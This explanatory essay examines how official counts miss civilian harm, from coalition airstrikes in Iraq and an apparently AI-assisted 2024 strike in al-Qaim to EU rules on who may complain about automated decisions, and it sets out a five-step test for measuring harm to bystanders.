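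A better objection is that the three areas were not chosen at random. All three were inhabited, and strikes on open ground presumably kill fewer civilians, so the rate may not apply to all 14,000 strikes. Khan and Gopal argue that their choices made the estimate too low, if anything. They left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been highest, and every strike after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call in aircraft. They also could not count the children of Islamic State members, because their families had fled or were in camps.

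The choice of areas doesn't explain the gap between the journalists' count of civilian deaths and the official counts within those areas. In central Qaiyara, the journalists found that 13 of 40 strikes had killed 43 civilians, 16 of them children aged 14 or younger. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force had acknowledged none.

### How the official count missed them

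The coalition's own personnel reported most of the deaths it acknowledged, for example when a car drove into the target area just before a bomb landed. People who were hidden from the cameras before a strike, such as a family indoors, usually stayed hidden afterwards.

When outside groups reported deaths, the coalition looked for a matching strike in its log and usually rejected the report if it found none. Sometimes it asked for more information. Piper, Dyke and Varghese describe requests to Airwars for details such as a building's coordinates. But the log was incomplete. The coalition had published a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water-sanitation plant, yet American analysts told Khan and Gopal that the coalition was unlikely to have bombed the plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away.

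Survivors had almost no way to correct the record. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul home of Basim Razzo and the house next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition published a video of the strike and described the target as a car-bomb factory. The next month, an internal review found that the strike had probably killed civilians, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman attributed to "an administrative oversight". With no office to hear his complaint, Razzo took a nine-page file to the desk for American citizens at the embassy in Baghdad. He spoke fluent English and had relatives and friends in the United States. Khan told Democracy Now! that many other survivors had no such connections.

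The visits also helped to distinguish two kinds of failure that look much the same on video of a strike. In about a third of the deadly strikes, Islamic State fighters or facilities appeared to have been nearby, so the civilians were bystanders. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby, which suggests that the coalition had misclassified the building or acted on old information.

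The coalition did not answer the specific allegations, although the journalists had sent it names, photographs and witnesses' contact details more than a month before publication. Human Rights Watch's *US-Led Coalition in Iraq's Lame Boast on Civilian Death Inquiries* (2017) criticises an email the coalition sent out that December to defend its record. The email contrasted the coalition's efforts to protect civilians with the abuses of Islamic State and the Syrian government. That comparison may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the count was right. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, had earlier argued, more relevantly, that outside critics could not assess strikes in as much detail as the coalition. Outsiders did lack the coalition's footage and strike log, but the coalition did not routinely send anyone to investigate on the ground.

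### Inside the Pentagon's own assessments

The New York Times later used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) found that investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The investigators judged 216 of the reports credible. In many cases, the unit that had carried out the strike also investigated it.

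Khan compared the military's explanations with what reporters found at the sites they visited:

| Finding | Share of cases in the military's records | Share of cases at the visited sites |
|---|---|---|
| The military mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| It failed to detect civilians who were there | About 20% | 37% |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The two columns do not cover the same cases, so some of the difference may come from which sites the reporters could reach. But the difference is also consistent with the method's weaknesses. An analyst who believed that a house held fighters and saw no bodies on a short video had little reason to conclude that the people inside were civilians.

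The 17% is also much lower than the share in Khan and Gopal's 2017 survey, which found no target for half of the deadly strikes. Sampling probably explains part of the difference. Most sites in the later comparison came from cases the military had already accepted as credible, whereas the 2017 survey covered every strike in an area, including those the military still regarded as successes. An auditor who starts from acknowledged mistakes will tend to miss the ones the operator hasn't noticed.

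Some of the files also contained a forecast to compare with the outcome. In June 2015 the coalition planned a night attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Displaced families were living in abandoned buildings nearby, but planners listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes that were expected to kill no civilians. Planners changed the weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The strike set off the factory's explosives, and as many as 70 people died.

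The model could predict zero because the method for estimating collateral damage leaves out secondary explosions. The planners also knew which number would get the strike approved. When approval depends on a forecast, an auditor should ask for the earlier versions as well as the final one.

A military spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, told the Times that mistakes happen even with the best technology, that the military investigates each credible report, and that investigators may be unable to visit a site in hostile territory. The danger could explain why nobody went during the fighting, but not why the military didn't go later, when reporters reached nearly a hundred of the sites in Iraq and Syria.

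### A strike that nobody could trace

In February 2024 an American missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside it. The United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. The military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

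Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, Central Command first replied that there was no indication anyone had used AI in the targeting. The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

This doesn't establish that AI caused al-Rawi's death. The software may have had nothing to do with the strike, or it may have identified the car correctly, in which case al-Rawi was a bystander. Nobody can now find out what part the software played. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent (*AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, 2026) that Central Command's answer implied it was not keeping records of its targeting assessments.

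To make an action traceable, an operator needs to save the model version, the score, the threshold in force, the information the human reviewer saw, and the forecast of harm to others. Without the model version, for example, a company can't tell whether its bans became more harmful after a software update. Keeping such records seems feasible even for armed forces, since the American agency that runs Maven has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products.

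Central Command also said it had found no errors in the vetting of the target or in the collateral damage estimate. Both statements could be true, because the published American method doesn't count unpredictable passers-by. Checking whether staff followed the procedure therefore doesn't establish whether the forecast was right.

A system's stated confidence can't replace either test. Air Force Times reports that an Air Force targeting AI was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions, though its stated confidence was 90%. A general said it had been trained on the wrong data. Testers using similar data might have missed the problem.

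The American military has since reduced its capacity to assess civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 people to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Central Command's casualty assessment team went from ten people to one.

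These cuts make the official totals harder to interpret, because fewer investigators may find fewer deaths. The totals also depend on the definition of a civilian death. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this figure excludes everyone who died in U.S. strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

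### Who gets a notice and who can complain?

Companies and public offices learn about many of their mistakes from appeals, so the rules on who may appeal determine what evidence they have. Suppose a platform closes 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake, and three other people use each account. Only account holders can appeal, and 30 of the 50 who were wrongly banned appeal and win. The platform will then have a record of 30 errors but no record of harm to the 3,000 other users, however much they lost.

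If a platform starts letting users other than the banned person complain about a ban, and 200 of them do, its bans will seem more harmful than before, even though only the right to complain has changed. Complaint numbers are therefore a poor way to compare two systems with different rules about who can complain.

The question reviewers ask also matters. If a wife complains that her photographs were in her husband's banned account, a reviewer who checks only whether he broke the rules will reject her complaint. The platform may even count the rejected complaint as confirmation that the ban was correct.

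European law gives most of its rights to the person who is the subject of the decision:

| Rule | Who can use it or must act | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person subject to a fully automated decision | Limits on such decisions, and in many cases human review | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Certain organisations that use high-risk AI | An assessment of who is likely to be affected | 2 December 2027 |
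| AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to a decision based on certain high-risk AI | An explanation | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Affected users of an online service | Reasons, and on most platforms a complaints procedure | 17 February 2024 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. If a lender's software refuses a mother a loan, she has these rights but her partner doesn't, even if he will have to pay for the car repairs. The American rule on credit notices similarly requires a notice only to an applicant.

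Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a list of bystanders. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe the categories of people likely to be affected and the harms those people may suffer. These categories can extend beyond the people the system scores, so a welfare office could include claimants' children. But Article 27 doesn't give the children a right to complain or require the office to count afterwards how many of them were harmed.

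These duties have not started yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

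Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but its start date is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 27 but not Article 86, so Article 86 seems to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

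The right to an explanation belongs to the person "subject to" the decision. Article 85 is broader, because it lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act complain to the authorities. A bystander could use it to report a missing assessment, but not a lawful decision that hurt her. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so none of these provisions would help the family of someone killed in an air strike.

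The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give affected users specific reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Larger online platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months and can't leave the response entirely to software. Someone who shares the account could argue that she is also an affected user, but the notice will normally go to the account holder's address. A service that only stores private files generally doesn't count as an online platform under the Act, so a family that lost its photographs there might be entitled to reasons but not to the complaints procedure.

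Article 23 of the same Act requires platforms to consider all the relevant circumstances before suspending people who often post clearly illegal content. These include how many such posts there were, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Other people's dependence on the account isn't on the list. A platform could treat it as relevant, but an auditor who checked only the listed factors would not notice if the platform ignored it.

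### A test in five steps

An operator can look for bystanders itself, without waiting for the law to give them a say. For example, a hypothetical storage company might suspect 400 accounts of sending spam and want to close them.

1. **List who is affected.** Before it acts, the company uses login records, shared folders and linked services to list the other people who use each account. It also notes groups it can't identify individually, such as the customers of a small firm.
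2. **Forecast.** It writes down how many people it expects each closure to affect and how many will lose something serious. It also sets a limit above which it will not expand the policy. Someone outside the team that wants the closures keeps the forecast, so that nobody can adjust it later.
3. **Act on a small scale.** The company closes 200 of the accounts, chosen at random, and only blocks outgoing mail on the other 200. It keeps all the files, so that it can reverse a closure. It makes sure that both groups include some heavily shared accounts.
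4. **Follow up the bystanders.** An outside interviewer contacts the people on the original list after a week and again after three months, and asks both groups the same questions.
5. **Compare the forecast with the outcome.** Suppose each group of accounts has 400 other users. Of these, 68 report a serious loss after the closures and eight do after the mail blocks. The closures therefore caused about 60 more serious losses than the narrower action did.

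| Closing 200 accounts | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Other users | 300 | 400 |
| Extra share with a serious loss | 5% | 15% |
| Extra people with a serious loss | 15 | 60 |

The company underestimated the number of users by a quarter, but it made a larger mistake in judging how much they depended on the accounts. An accurate count would have raised the forecast only from 15 to 20. If the company had set its limit at 30, it should not close any more accounts this way. It could give the other users time to download their files. It could then write a new forecast and run the test again.

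The random choice in the third step is unsuitable when waiting would be dangerous, for example if a suspect is sending threats. The company should act on such an account at once and leave it out of the comparison, but still follow up the account's other users.

An army can't try out a bombing policy to see who dies. It can still test its forecasts of how many people are in a house, by making them for houses it has no intention of attacking and then sending someone to count. After real strikes, once an area is safe, it can visit randomly chosen sites, including some where nobody has reported a death.
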